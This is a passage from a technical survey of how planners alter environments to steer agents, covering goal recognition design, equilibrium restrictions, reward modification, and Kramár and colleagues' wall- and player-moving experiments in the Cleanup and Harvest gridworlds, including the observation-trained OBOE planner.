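Both methods reached the same average wcd in three of these domains. In the first grid domain, GER did slightly better, averaging 1.8 against the earlier method's 2.2. GER is faster mainly because it computes the plans once and then compares their opening steps, while the earlier method solves new planning problems for every candidate.

However, the averages leave out most of the problems. The earlier method's average of 119.9 seconds, for example, covers only the 8 problems out of 60 that it improved. Neither method lowered the wcd of any problem in the fifth domain, logistics. GER improved about 16% of problems across all the transparency and privacy metrics, and 27.5% across the metrics based on distance. A method can fail to improve a problem because no improvement exists or because time runs out. On problems with very many optimal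 plans, GER sometimes spent the full 15 minutes computing the library and never began to search.

In principle, a planner could give GER the collective return or the Gini index as its metric. But the planner would then have to predict how several agents respond to each candidate and to one another, and it cannot do that from a library of one agent's plans.

### Skipping candidates that cannot win

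A planner can save time by ruling out many candidates at once. Keren, Pineda and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Heuristic Search for Optimal Environment Redesign*, do this for *utility-maximising design*, in which the planner, like the agent, wants to maximise the agent's expected return. In their main example, a robot vacuum cleaner has to collect dirt from a furnished room as quickly as possible, but it sometimes slips. The planner can remove furniture or lay tiles with better grip, up to a fixed number of changes.

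To estimate how much removing one chair would help, the program first evaluates clearing all the furniture from that part of the room. Clearing everything is a *dominating modification*, meaning one that is at least as good as the change being considered, so its value is an optimistic estimate for removing the chair. The program stores this estimate and reuses it for every other piece of furniture in the same area. It always explores the most promising candidate next, and stops when a fully evaluated design is at least as good as the optimistic estimates for all the others. If clearing a whole corner of the room would barely help, the program does not need to examine each piece in it.

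The savings grow with the budget. With three changes to the vacuum robot's room, exhaustive search took 230 seconds on average and the search with stored estimates took about 6 seconds. In a block-stacking domain with a budget of four, the search with stored estimates examined about 1,900 nodes representing combinations of changes, while a rival method that makes the design choices part of the agent's own planning problem examined about 795,000. In a domain where trucks and planes deliver boxes, no method solved any problem with a budget of three or more within 20 minutes.

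Keren and colleagues prove that clearing the whole area gives a safe estimate if the order of the changes does not matter and no change ever makes the agent worse off. Both conditions hold if every change only gives the agent more options, since an agent that plans perfectly can ignore options it does not want.

With several agents, extra options can do harm, as the connecting road did to the 4,000 drivers in the Braess network. A planner that judged one new road by imagining all the new roads in a district could therefore underestimate its benefit and discard the best road on the list. This pruning is safe with a single agent that plans perfectly, but using it to steer a group would need a separate argument.

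### Agents that do not plan optimally

People often don't take the shortest route. Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, allow for this by letting the planner use any model of the agent's behavior, including one learned from human players. The planner can both block and unblock cells, with either one shared budget or a separate budget for each kind of change.

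Their method replaces the exact calculation of wcd with a *surrogate*, a cheap model that estimates the score of a candidate. They generate 150,000 random grids, compute the wcd of each for the chosen kind of agent, and train a neural network to predict it from the layout. The search then tries to minimise

predicted wcd(w′, h) + Σᵢ λᵢ (cᵢ(w, w′) − Bᵢ)

where w is the original layout, w′ the modified one and h the model of the agent. For each kind of change i, cᵢ is the cost, Bᵢ the budget and λᵢ a penalty on spending. The gradient of this expression indicates which cell it would be most useful to change. The program changes that cell, or the next best one if the change is not allowed, and then recomputes the gradient. It continues until the process converges.

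On six-by-six grids, the new method took about 0.2 seconds, compared with 2 seconds for exhaustive search, and reduced wcd by a similar amount. On 13-by-13 grids, exhaustive search and an older pruning method both took more than an hour per grid. The new method also reduced wcd more than *greedy* searches, which repeatedly make whichever single change helps most.

The faster search can stop at a layout that is not the best one. Because it looks for low predictions, it may favour layouts whose wcd the network underestimates. A planner can guard against this by computing the true wcd of the final layout. The planner also cannot set the budget directly, but has to choose the penalties λᵢ and see how much budget the search uses.

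Kasumba and colleagues then tested the method on people. They recorded 200 online workers finding their way through small grids. A model that assumed shortest routes predicted 71% of the moves in the test data, and one trained on the workers' own behaviour predicted 84%. Another 200 workers then played on either original or modified grids. The grids designed with the learned model made it easiest to infer a worker's goal from the first part of the route. Kasumba and colleagues acknowledge that the same technique could be used for surveillance.

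### Forbidding an action to everyone

Oesterle and Sharon (2023), in *Socially Optimal Non-discriminatory Restrictions for Continuous-Action Games*, study a planner that steers several agents by forbidding some actions to all of them. They start from a *social game*, which consists of a set of players N, one set of actions A that all the players share, a utility function uᵢ for each player, and a social utility function u that represents the planner's objective. A *restriction* R is the part of A that remains allowed. If the restricted game has more than one equilibrium, the planner judges R by the worst:

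S(R) = the lowest u(a) among all equilibria a of the game restricted to R

In one of their examples, two companies each decide how much of a product to make. The product sells for 120 minus the total quantity and costs 12 per unit to make, so a company that makes q₁ while its rival makes q₂ earns q₁(108 − q₁ − q₂). Its best choice is 54 − q₂/2. Both companies choose best only when each makes 36 units and earns 36 × 36 = 1,296. Now suppose the planner forbids each company from making more than 27 units. If its rival makes 27, a company would like to make 40.5, so each makes the permitted maximum and earns 27 × 54 = 1,458, 12.5% more than without the limit.

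The planner's objective here is the sum of the two companies' profits, which leaves out the customers. The cap raises the price from 48 to 66. The companies together gain 324, but customers lose 1,134 by the usual measure, the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they do pay. A planner that included customers in the group would reject the cap.

Oesterle and Sharon's algorithm searches for a good restriction without needing to know in advance which actions to forbid. It starts with every action allowed and finds the worst equilibrium. For each action that a player uses in that equilibrium, it creates a new restriction that forbids a small interval around the action. It repeats these steps on each restricted game until nothing is left to forbid, keeping the best restriction it has found. In the example, it would begin by forbidding quantities close to 36.

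The algorithm can skip all other restrictions because they cannot raise S(R). If a restriction still allows every action in the worst equilibrium, that equilibrium survives, since removing options cannot give any player a better one. This reasoning holds for groups, unlike the pruning rule for a single agent, because it concerns an equilibrium and not one agent's best plan.

In tests on 191 versions of the two-company game, the restrictions raised total profit by about 12.5%, as theory predicts, and ruled out about a quarter of the possible quantities. In a version of Braess's paradox with two players who divide their traffic between routes, the gain was at most about 6%, and it was zero when the selfish choice was already best for the group.

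The algorithm needs a subroutine that finds the worst equilibrium, and Oesterle and Sharon provide one only for games with quadratic utility functions. The utility functions must also be known in advance, and each action must be a single number. *Self-Learning Restriction-Based Governance of Multi-Agent Systems* (Oesterle, 2024) extends the approach to games with changing states that agents see only in part. The planner adjusts the restrictions as it observes the system. Oesterle reports significant gains in welfare over unrestricted play, but does not expect there to be an efficient method for learning the best restrictions in general.

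### The smallest change that produces a chosen equilibrium

A planner may already know how it wants the agents to behave and look for the smallest change that gets them there. *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2024) solves this problem for two-player games in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. The planner changes only the rewards, not the transition function, which determines how the players' actions change the state of the game.

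The planner wants the target behaviour to be the only equilibrium. In a game with a single round, every action that a player uses in the target must give the same payoff against the opponent's target behaviour, every other action must give strictly less, and a certain matrix built from the payoffs must be invertible. This is possible only if both players use the same number of actions in the target. In a game with several rounds, these conditions must hold in every state at every step.

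One of their examples starts from a five-action version of rock-paper-scissors that adds fire and water. Fire beats the three original actions, water beats fire, and the original actions beat water. At equilibrium, players choose fire and water a third of the time each and the other three a ninth of the time each. The planner wants an equilibrium that is easier to play, with all five actions equally likely. It only needs to raise the stake from 1 to 3 when fire meets water.

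Wu and colleagues' program handled one-round games with 512 actions per player in about ten seconds on a laptop. It is much faster than a search over walls, partly because a planner can only add or remove a wall but can change a reward by any amount, which allows methods that move smoothly towards the best answer.

In these games one player's gain is always the other's loss, so the planner can make a game fairer or simpler but cannot raise the players' total return, which is always zero. Wu and colleagues also point out that someone malicious could use the method to favour one player.

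### What each kind of limit protects

A fixed list limits the kinds of change the planner can make. If the fire exits are not on the list, the planner cannot block them, whatever the budget or metric. But the planner will also miss any good change that nobody thought to include, such as unblocking a cell when the list contains only removals.

Budgets limit how much the planner changes the environment, which may be a poor measure of how much the agents are affected. On the five-by-five grid, blocking one cell is enough to make the robot's first step reveal its goal, while blocking a corner cell that the robot never visits has no effect on it. To keep the disruption small, a planner would need to limit the effect on the agents, for example by capping how much longer any agent's route may become.

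A rule of equal treatment limits how far the planner can single out individuals. Without it, the planner could leave each player only one permitted action, chosen for them, which amounts to giving orders. The rule also reduces the number of options to search. With three actions, there are seven ways to leave at least one allowed, so there are seven possible common restrictions. If ten players could each have their own restriction, there would be 7¹⁰ combinations, or about 282 million.

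Imposing the same restrictions on every agent can give the group a lower total payoff than restricting agents differently. Oesterle and Sharon turn Braess's paradox into a game with two players and three actions, in which both players choose the same action and get 1 each. Forbidding that action to both raises the total from 2 to 4. With a different restriction for each player, the planner could raise it to 5.

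A rule that is the same for everyone may not affect everyone equally. In the earlier example, the cap raises both companies' profits by the same amount because they have the same costs. A road closure also applies to every driver, but those who live along the road may lose far more than the rest. To protect them, the planner has to count their losses in its objective or set a separate limit on how much any one agent may lose.

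## Moving players, waste and walls in two gridworld games

A formula can predict a company's response to a production cap, but nobody has one for how programs that learned a game by trial and error will respond to a new wall. The surest way to find out is to let them play on. Kramár and colleagues did this with five such programs in two games, Cleanup and Harvest. They stopped each game partway through, made one change, and let the same players continue. By trying every change on a list, they measured how far a planner could push the collective return and the Gini index in either direction.

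Both games take place on a grid and last 1,000 steps. An apple is again worth 1. Each player sees only a 15-by-15 window around itself, while the planner sees the whole map.

### Cleanup

The Cleanup map is 18 by 25 cells, with an orchard on the right and an aquifer on the left. Waste appears in the aquifer at a constant rate and slows apple growth. Kramár and colleagues based their version on an open-source one, whose default settings appear in *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning* (2022). When the water is clean, an empty orchard cell has a 5% chance per step of growing an apple. The chance falls linearly as waste builds up, to 2.5% when waste covers a fifth of the water and to zero at two fifths. Each episode starts with no apples and slightly too much waste for any to grow.

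A player can remove waste with a cleaning beam but earns nothing for it. Clean water benefits everyone, so each player would rather pick apples while the others clean. If nobody cleans, there are no apples to pick. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, call this a public goods dilemma. Players also have a second beam, which takes 50 reward from whoever it hits and 1 from the player firing it.

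A group can solve this dilemma and still divide the work badly. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) trained groups of five on a Cleanup map of the same size. Their most productive group gathered 1,530 apples per episode, but its two poorest players did 96% of the cleaning and the poorest earned nothing. Another group shared both the cleaning and the apples almost equally and gathered about 12% less. The loss from sharing can be much smaller. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, Gallego (2026) had language models write programs for ten players. Programs written to help the worst-off player usually rotated the cleaning, and the best of them lowered the total by only about 1%.

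### Harvest

Harvest has no waste. Its apples grow back faster near other apples and not at all in a patch that has been picked bare, so it poses the same dilemma as the orchard games that Willis and Perolat studied. The fining beam works as in Cleanup, except that the fine is 30.

The map is 35 by 23 cells, with apples growing in rooms at its four corners. A player can guard a room by firing a beam at anyone who enters. When Perolat and colleagues gave a beam to only one of twelve players, that player took over a territory, kept its apples growing and gathered more than any other player. Guarding a room can therefore protect its apples from overpicking while leaving the other players with less.

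Rooms also slow down a greedy player. In *SocialJax* experiments by Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), one greedy player could severely damage the others' harvest on an open map. When the apples were in two rooms, it took more than one greedy player to do that much damage, because a player that had stripped the first room still had to find the entrance to the second.

### Teaching the players to cooperate

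Players that learn only from the apples they pick themselves usually fail at both games. Hughes and colleagues found this in 2018 with a standard baseline learning method. In the SocialJax experiments, self-interested learners scored 0 in Cleanup, while learners that exchanged part of their rewards averaged 1,780. On the open Harvest map, self-interested learners scored 67 and learners with a fully shared reward scored 420. The problem persists with newer methods and players. Mohamed and colleagues report that self-interested learners still rarely clean. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) had teams of five language-model agents play versions of the games with hidden rules, and every team eventually exhausted the apples in the Harvest version.

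Moving players around would reveal little if they collected few apples wherever they stood, so Kramár and colleagues changed the rewards for cleaning waste in Cleanup. They trained a "prosocial" policy, which received an additional reward of 1 for each unit of waste it cleaned, and an "antisocial" policy, which lost 1 for each unit. Groups of five players mixed the two policies in ratios of 1:4, 2:3, 3:2 or 4:1. After training, these groups collected close to the greatest possible number of apples.

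In Harvest, they changed a rule during training. An attempt to pick an apple could fail if fewer than three others were within a distance of 2. With k others nearby, the probability of failure was 2⁻ᵏ:

| Other apples nearby | Chance that picking fails |
|---|---|
| 2 | 25% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 0 | 100% |

A player could thus never take the last apple in a neighbourhood. Hughes and colleagues had used a similar restriction to produce cooperative players for their tests.

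These choices limit what the results show. The planner steers groups that already cooperate fairly well, partly because their designers made them do so. The experiments therefore don't test whether a well-placed wall would stop a group from stripping its orchard. The players also keep their policies after the planner changes the environment.

Without a planner, the Cleanup groups had an average collective return of 1,570.2 and a Gini index of 0.1966. In Harvest, the figures were 584.6 and 0.3139. For comparison, a group of five in which one player gets nothing and the other four share equally has a Gini index of 0.2.

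### The five candidate sets

The planner may make one change per episode, at step 325 in Cleanup and at step 30 in Harvest. Each set of candidate changes includes the null intervention, which leaves the environment as it is.

| Game | Type of change | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | Move one player | 5 players × 7 places + 1 = 36 |
| Cleanup | Shift the waste | 5 ways + 1 = 6 |
| Cleanup | Shift the apples | 5 ways + 1 = 6 |
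| Harvest | Add a wall | 15 walls + 1 = 16 |
| Harvest | Remove a stretch of wall | 15 stretches + 1 = 16 |

The seven places are the four corners of the map, the middle of its left and right sides, and one interior point. Waste can shift up, down, left, right or towards the vertical centre, as if falling in that direction. It stays within the aquifer, and its amount does not change. Apples can shift in the same five ways within the orchard.

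Cleanup uses the same map in every episode, so one list of options always works. Harvest generates a new map for each episode. A corner room can be 6 or 9 cells high and 12 or 15 wide, and a fifth of the time its walls may have holes in them. Some rooms have no walls. No fixed list of walls would be valid on every map, so Kramár and colleagues generate 15 valid options for each episode.

To remove a wall, their program picks a random wall cell, chooses horizontal or vertical, and removes a random length of wall in each direction from that cell. To add a wall, it picks a cell with no wall or player, again chooses horizontal or vertical, and finds how far a wall could extend. It then randomly divides that length into a gap, a wall and another gap.

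For this division, the program uses a Dirichlet-multinomial distribution with parameters ½, 2 and ½. On average, the wall takes up 2 / (½ + 2 + ½), or two thirds, of the available length. Because the outer parameters are small, a gap disappears fairly often. If 12 cells are available, the wall reaches a given end about 40% of the time, so some candidates block a passage completely while others leave a way around.

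The previous section's methods for listed modifications search through combinations up to a budget, but this planner gets only a random sample of 15 walls. A much better wall may be possible on the same map, so the Harvest results may understate what walls could do.

### Twenty tasks and three reference planners

For each of the five types of change, the planner can try to raise or lower either the collective return or the Gini index, which gives 20 tasks. Few real planners would want to reduce the total harvest or increase inequality, but the harmful tasks show how much damage the same candidate changes can do.

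Kramár and colleagues compared three simple ways of choosing. One is the random planner, whose score is the average result over all candidates. Another is the best constant planner, which makes the same change in every episode, such as always moving the waste upwards. In Cleanup, they chose the change with the best average result over all the test episodes. In Harvest, the available walls differ each time, so the only constant choice is to do nothing.

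The third planner uses the game itself as a simulator. For each candidate, it works as follows:

1. It makes the change and plays the episode to the end five times, with different random choices by the players.
2. It averages the metric over four of these runs.
3. It selects the candidate with the best average.
4. It uses the fifth run of that candidate as the score.

Choosing among 36 moves therefore requires 144 simulated endings, plus one more for the score. To measure inequality, the planner computes the Gini index of each run and then averages the indices, because averaging the players' returns first would bias the result.

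Kramár and colleagues kept a task only if the simulator-based planner did significantly better, at the 5% level, than both the random planner and the best constant planner. They tested this on 250 Cleanup episodes for each of the four mixes of players and on 5,000 Harvest episodes. If the simulator-based planner cannot beat random choice, the changes may have no useful effect. If it cannot beat a constant choice, a planner may not need to look at the state of the game.

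Eleven tasks passed:

| Type of change | Tasks kept |
|---|---|
| Move a player | Lower the total; lower the Gini index; raise the Gini index |
| Shift the waste | Lower the total |
| Shift the apples | None |
| Add a wall | All four |
| Remove a wall | Raise the total; lower the Gini index; raise the Gini index |

A change can have an effect even in a task that was removed. In Cleanup, for example, moving a player could raise the total by 12.6, but the best constant move raised it by 11.3, and the difference was not significant. A planner whose only goal was a higher total could make that same move every time.

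### How far the planner could move each metric

The following table gives the simulator-based planner's average effect on the collective return, compared with doing nothing. The percentages are shares of each game's baseline.

| Type of change | Trying to lower the total | Trying to raise the total | Choosing at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a player | −71.8 (−4.6%) | +12.6 (+0.8%) | −4.5 (−0.3%) |
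| Shift the waste | −14.1 (−0.9%) | +23.6 (+1.5%) | +6.8 (+0.4%) |
| Add a wall | −99.1 (−17.0%) | +71.2 (+12.2%) | −1.5 (−0.3%) |
| Remove a wall | +3.1 (+0.5%) | +37.8 (+6.5%) | +12.9 (+2.2%) |

Walls had much larger effects than anything the planner did in Cleanup. Timing may be part of the reason. A new wall affects 970 of the 1,000 steps, while a change in Cleanup comes almost a third of the way through the episode. The two games also differ in many other ways, so these results don't show that walls are generally more powerful than moving players.

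The effects on the Gini index were as follows:

| Type of change | Trying to lower the index | Trying to raise the index | Choosing at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a player | −0.0039 (−2.0%) | +0.0481 (+24.5%) | +0.0026 (+1.3%) |
| Shift the waste | −0.0004 (−0.2%) | +0.0005 (+0.3%) | +0.0001 (+0.1%) |
| Add a wall | −0.0219 (−7.0%) | +0.0993 (+31.6%) | +0.0152 (+4.8%) |
| Remove a wall | −0.0093 (−3.0%) | +0.0092 (+2.9%) | −0.0007 (−0.2%) |

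A randomly chosen new wall barely changed the collective return in Harvest but made the players' returns noticeably less equal. A planner that monitored only the collective return would have missed this. Kramár and colleagues report each task's effect only on the metric it optimises, so we don't know whether the walls that raised the collective return also made the players' returns less equal.

### Doing harm and doing good with the same candidates

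In Cleanup, moving one player could lower the total almost six times as much as it could raise it. The most likely explanation is that the groups were already close to the best possible harvest, which left little room for improvement.

The loss of 71.8 is also too large to come from the moved player's lost time alone. Players average about 0.3 apples per step, so even a walk of 37 steps from one corner to the opposite one should lose a player only about 12 apples. The move probably hurts the other players too. For instance, someone who was keeping the water clean may end up far from the aquifer, which slows growth across the whole orchard. In a quarter of the test episodes the group had only one prosocial player, so it may have depended heavily on a single cleaner. This is an inference, since Kramár and colleagues do not report which moves did the most harm.

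Increasing inequality was also easier than reducing it, by a factor of about twelve when moving players and 4.5 when adding walls. A player's position can greatly affect its share. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) makes Cleanup deliberately unfair by starting two players near the orchard and two near the waste. One wall could increase inequality by cutting a player off from the apples. Making five unequal players more equal with one wall is harder, because the wall has to help the poorer ones or hold back the richer ones without creating a new gap.

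But shifting the waste to help raised the total more than shifting it to harm lowered it, and even a random shift helped slightly. Shifting waste doesn't change how much there is, so it presumably helps by making the waste quicker to clean. The cleaning beam has a limited range, so waste piled up on one side may be easier to remove.

Removing walls showed the opposite pattern from moving players. Even a random removal raised Harvest's total by 2.2%, and a planner that tried to lower the total failed. This may be because walls mainly protect apples from greedy players, and these players had learned restraint. The SocialJax results fit this explanation, since learners with a fully shared reward scored 420 on the open Harvest map but 338 on the map with two rooms. Removing walls might lower the total if the players were greedier.

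The candidate set therefore affects how much harm a planner with a bad objective can do. In Harvest, a planner that could add walls cut the total by 17%. When the planner could only remove walls, four simulations per candidate revealed no change that lowered the total, but the planner could still raise the Gini index by 2.9%. Limiting it to removals thus protected the total better than it protected equality.

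### Why moving the apples made no measurable difference

Kramár and colleagues report that even the simulator-based planner had no significant effect when it shifted the apples in Cleanup. They do not explain why, but the rules of the game suggest a reason. New apples grow at a rate that depends on the waste, not on where the existing apples are. Shifting apples changes neither the waste nor the number of apples, so at most it makes the existing ones slightly easier or harder to reach.

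Any such advantage would also be brief. When the water is clean, an empty orchard cell takes 20 steps on average to grow a new apple, and 675 steps remain after the change. Players soon pick the apples that moved, and new ones appear all over the orchard. A small effect may still exist, but it would be hard to detect against random variation between episodes.

Moving apples could matter much more in Harvest, because apples there grow back only near other apples. Gathering them into dense patches would speed up regrowth, while scattering them could stop it. Kramár and colleagues did not include this change.

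### Why the simulator-based planner is not a true optimum

Kramár and colleagues call the simulator-based planner "ideal" in quotation marks. Its simulator is perfect, but it still makes mistakes because it bases each decision on only four runs per candidate. When it tried to raise Cleanup's total by shifting waste, it gained 23.6, while a constant planner that made the same shift every time gained 29.1. That shift was among the simulator-based planner's six candidates, so a perfect planner would have done at least as well. The comparison slightly favours the constant planner, because Kramár and colleagues chose its shift using the same episodes they used to score it.

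The attempt to lower Harvest's total by removing walls is a clearer case. The planner raised the total by 3.1, even though it could always have done nothing and left the total unchanged.

Suppose, for example, that one of 16 candidates raises the total by 20 and the other 15 have no effect. The result of a single run varies by chance with a standard deviation of 40, so the average of four runs has a standard deviation of 20. At least one of the 15 will often look better than the good candidate by luck, so the planner picks the good one only about 26% of the time and gains about 5 on average instead of 20.

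If the planner also scored its choice on those four runs, it would report an average gain of about 38, because it tends to choose candidates that happened to do well on them. Scoring on a fifth run gives the correct figure of about 5, but doesn't improve the planner's choices.

van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, proves that both errors are general. Taking the highest average as an estimate of the best option's value gives too high a figure on average, unless the best option is certain to come out on top. Choosing with one set of runs and scoring with another gives too low a figure on average if there is any chance of choosing an option that is not the best. As an illustration, he cites a test of a classification program whose true error rate was 50%. Reporting the best result among several settings gave an error rate of 41.7%, while choosing and scoring on separate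 data gave 54.2%.

The gain of 71.2 from adding walls is therefore a fair estimate of what this planner achieves with four runs per candidate. It probably understates the gain from always choosing the best of the 16 options. The same noise affects the filter, since a task may have failed it only because four runs were too few to find the right change.

In the invented example, increasing to 64 runs per candidate would let the planner find the good one more than 95% of the time, but each decision would require 1,024 simulated endings instead of 64. Kramár and colleagues suggest that a model trained on a large and varied set of past episodes can sometimes lead to better choices than a perfect simulator that runs only a few times, and their own models did so on several of the 11 tasks.

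## Choosing a change from past observation alone

Kramár and colleagues designed a planner that learns only from recordings of groups that nobody has interfered with, then chooses among untried changes. They call the method *Optimize By Observational Extrapolation*, or OBOE. It could help a town that is considering a roundabout, for example. The town cannot run the next year repeatedly under every possible layout. It could pay for a traffic simulator, but that would take time to build and may leave out things that turn out to matter, such as bad weather or electric scooters. The town probably does have records of ordinary traffic, which are the kind of data OBOE uses.

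OBOE scores candidate changes with a surrogate, as the goal recognition method of Kasumba and colleagues does. They trained their surrogate on the kind of layout it would later score, but OBOE's training data contain no interventions.

### From recorded games to a chosen wall

For each game, the method works as follows:

1. Record about 200,000 episodes in which no planner intervenes.
2. Train a network to predict, from the state at any step, the rewards each player will collect between then and the end of the episode.
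3. When it is time to intervene, take a snapshot of the current state and make one edited copy for each candidate, plus an unedited copy for the null intervention.
4. Run the network on each copy to get the players' predicted future returns.
5. Add the rewards each player has collected so far.
6. Compute the collective return or the Gini index from these totals.
7. Make the change with the best result.

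If Cᵢ is what player i has collected so far and Fᵢ is the network's prediction of what it will still collect, the score of candidate a in state s is

Q(s, a) = M( C₁ + F₁(s′ₐ(s)), …, Cₖ + Fₖ(s′ₐ(s)) )

where s′ₐ(s) is the edited state and M the objective, as before. The network predicts the players' returns and not M itself, so the planner can switch from the collective return to the Gini index without any retraining. It can also consider any change that someone can write into the snapshot.

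OBOE scores 36 ways to move a player with 36 quick calculations, while the simulator-based planner needs 144 simulated endings. But OBOE relies on recordings that contain 200 million steps per game, about as many as the simulator-based planner would use for 2,000 decisions in Cleanup. OBOE therefore makes most sense when the records already exist or when nobody can build a good simulator.

### Three ways to read a map

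Kramár and colleagues tried three types of network. A *multi-layer perceptron* receives the whole state as one list of numbers and has no built-in information about which cells are neighbours. A *convolutional network* slides small filters across the map, so a pattern it learns in one place carries over to others. A *relational forward model* treats players and map cells as points in a graph and computes how each point affects each player.

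The relational model comes from *Relational Forward Models for Multi-Agent Learning* (Tacchetti, Song and colleagues, 2018). A small network computes a list of numbers, called a message, for every link from a cell or player to a player. The model adds up the messages that arrive at each player, and another small network turns the sum into a prediction. In Tacchetti and colleagues' tests on three other games, models without such links were among the worst at predicting the players' next moves. The size of a message also indicated which object a player was about to approach. OBOE uses a simpler version without memory of earlier steps.

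On 1,000 ordinary episodes held out from training, the convolutional network predicted returns most accurately in both games, with a mean squared error of 748 in Cleanup and 1,205 in Harvest. The relational model came second, with 757 and 1,291, and the perceptron last, with 775 and 1,485. Part of this error comes from chance events during the games, which no network could predict from the snapshot.

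### Results on the 11 tasks

To compare tasks, Kramár and colleagues measure how much of the simulator-based planner's advantage over random choice OBOE achieves:

effectiveness = (OBOE's effect − random effect) / (simulator-based planner's effect − random effect)

On this scale, choosing at random scores 0% and matching the simulator-based planner scores 100%. OBOE can score above 100% because the simulator-based planner often picks the wrong candidate.

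The average over all 11 tasks and all three networks was 56%. That average hides a wide spread, even for a single network. When the goal was to raise Harvest's total by removing walls, random choice gained 12.9, the simulator-based planner 37.8 and the relational model 44.4:

(44.4 − 12.9) / (37.8 − 12.9) = 31.5 / 24.9 ≈ 127%

When the goal was to raise the same total by adding walls, random choice lost 1.5, the simulator-based planner gained 71.2 and the relational model gained only 13.4:

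(13.4 + 1.5) / (71.2 + 1.5) = 14.9 / 72.7 ≈ 20%

Averaging the scores for each type of change gives the following:

| Type of change | Tasks | Perceptron | Convolutional | Relational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a player | 3 | 55% | 117% | 109% |
| Shift the waste | 1 | 73% | 127% | 70% |
| Add a wall | 4 | 8% | 8% | 28% |
| Remove a wall | 3 | 69% | 39% | 77% |
| All tasks | 11 | 43% | 57% | 67% |

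Only the relational model beat random choice on every task. The other two did worse than random when adding walls to lower the Gini index and when removing walls to raise it. The convolutional network had been the most accurate on ordinary games, so accuracy there is not enough to identify the best network for choosing changes. Kramár and colleagues warn against ranking the three types of network based on two games.

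When most of the candidate changes are harmful, a planner can also beat random choice and still do harm. In Harvest, adding a random wall raises the Gini index by 0.0152. The planner using the relational model tried to lower the index but raised it by 0.0028, for a score of 33%. It would have scored 41% if it had never built anything. The null intervention was always an option, so the network must often have predicted improvements that did not occur.

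In Cleanup, OBOE was most effective when used to harm the group. The relational model lowered the group's total by 96.7, or about 6%, by moving one player, while the simulator-based planner lowered it by 71.8. This suggests that someone who wanted to harm a group could also do so without a simulator.

### Walls unlike any in the recordings

The low scores for adding walls may be due to how the Harvest maps are made. The recordings include rooms whose walls are complete, have holes or are missing, so a map with a stretch of wall removed looks much like the recorded maps. But an added wall can stand by itself in open space, which no wall in the recordings does, so the network has to extrapolate from the walls of rooms.

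The scores fit this explanation, but there are others. The simulator-based planner had more to gain from adding walls, so a given percentage of that gain is harder to reach. That cannot be the whole reason, since the relational model's advantage over random choice was also smaller in absolute terms, at 14.9 apples compared with 31.5. New walls may also be harder to judge, because one cell can determine whether a wall closes a passage or leaves a way around. One could separate these explanations by adding free-floating walls to some of the recorded games, retraining the network and checking whether the gap closes, but Kramár and colleagues do not report such a test.

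A network can fail in unfamiliar situations even when it has learned its surroundings well. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined a network trained on random taxi routes through Manhattan. It chose a legal turn 99% of the time, and they found an accurate map of the streets inside it. But when they replaced three quarters of its turns with the legal turn it rated least likely, it attempted an impossible turn on about a quarter of the rides. They traced the errors to situations that were very rare in training, such as being far from the destination after many turns, where the network failed to track its position on its map.

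Learned models can evaluate new layouts very well when the agents are simple. In *Digital Twins for Multi-Agent Systems*, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) trained graph networks on simulated oscillators that each adjust their rhythm to their neighbours. To make them move in step, the planner could add or remove links, remove oscillators or change how strongly they affect one another. Using several learned models to simulate every candidate, the planner achieved about 99% of the possible improvement over random choice, compared with about 72% using a single simplified model.

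An oscillator follows the same rule before and after the change, and the models learn that rule one step at a time, so a new link only adds a familiar interaction in a new place. A player in Harvest chooses its moves with its own large network, which may behave quite differently when it meets an unfamiliar wall. OBOE also predicts the return for the rest of the episode all at once, without predicting how the players would get around the wall.

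### When a prediction is also an effect

Records can be misleading even when they contain many examples of the change. If a region builds roundabouts only at its most dangerous junctions, and they remove only some of the extra danger, the records will show more accidents at roundabouts than elsewhere. A model that uses only the layout will then predict that a new roundabout causes accidents. This is *confounding*, in which something missing from the data (here, how dangerous the junction was originally) affects both where roundabouts are built and how many accidents happen.

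OBOE's defence is that a complete snapshot leaves nothing out. Suppose s describes everything about the game that matters for what happens next, and each player chooses its moves by a fixed rule that depends only on s. The future then depends on s and on chance, and it makes no difference how the game got there. So

E[ future return | the game reached s by itself ] = E[ future return | the planner put the game into s ]

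A network that predicts the left side from recordings also predicts the right side, which is what the planner wants to know.

Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, state the general condition that no unrecorded factor may affect both the thing the planner changes and the outcome. They also show that data can look like a Markov process without meeting this condition. In one example, both the passive records and the results of deliberate actions have that form, yet the policy that looks best in the records takes the wrong action in every state. More records of the same kind would not correct the mistake.

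The snapshot in OBOE is almost complete. It contains the positions of players, apples, waste and walls, each player's last action and reward, and the time. It leaves out the players' memories, meaning the information each player's network carries from one step to the next. In Cleanup, a player beside the aquifer may have gone there because it was about to clean. If the planner puts a different player on the same spot, that player may not be about to clean, and the network trained on these snapshots will predict cleaner water than the group gets. The snapshot reduces this problem by including whether each player has the prosocial or the antisocial policy. Without that, the network could learn that whoever stands near the water is a cleaner.

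*WhatIf* (2026), which concerns robots that handle objects, points out that hidden information makes the outcome uncertain but confounds the prediction only if it also influenced the recorded behaviour. For example, the random numbers that will decide where the next apples grow are hidden from the planner, but they don't confound its prediction because they had no influence on where the players went. The high scores for moving players suggest that the missing memories did not matter much in Cleanup either.

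With people, the hidden part may be much larger. A driver's destination, for example, affects both where the car is now and where it goes next. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell, 2026) studies recordings of agents with hidden intentions in three simulated coordination tasks. Its remedy is to have the agents take some actions at random while being recorded, so that those actions don't depend on their intentions. In a navigation task, more randomness cut the error on unfamiliar behaviour by a factor of up to about 100, while recording more episodes made little difference.

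This remedy requires someone to interfere with the agents, so it goes beyond past observation. It may also need a lot of data, because the error bound that Ghosh and colleagues derive implies that the number of episodes needed can grow exponentially with the number of agents. Ghosh and colleagues advise against such random actions outside simulation without a separate safety system.

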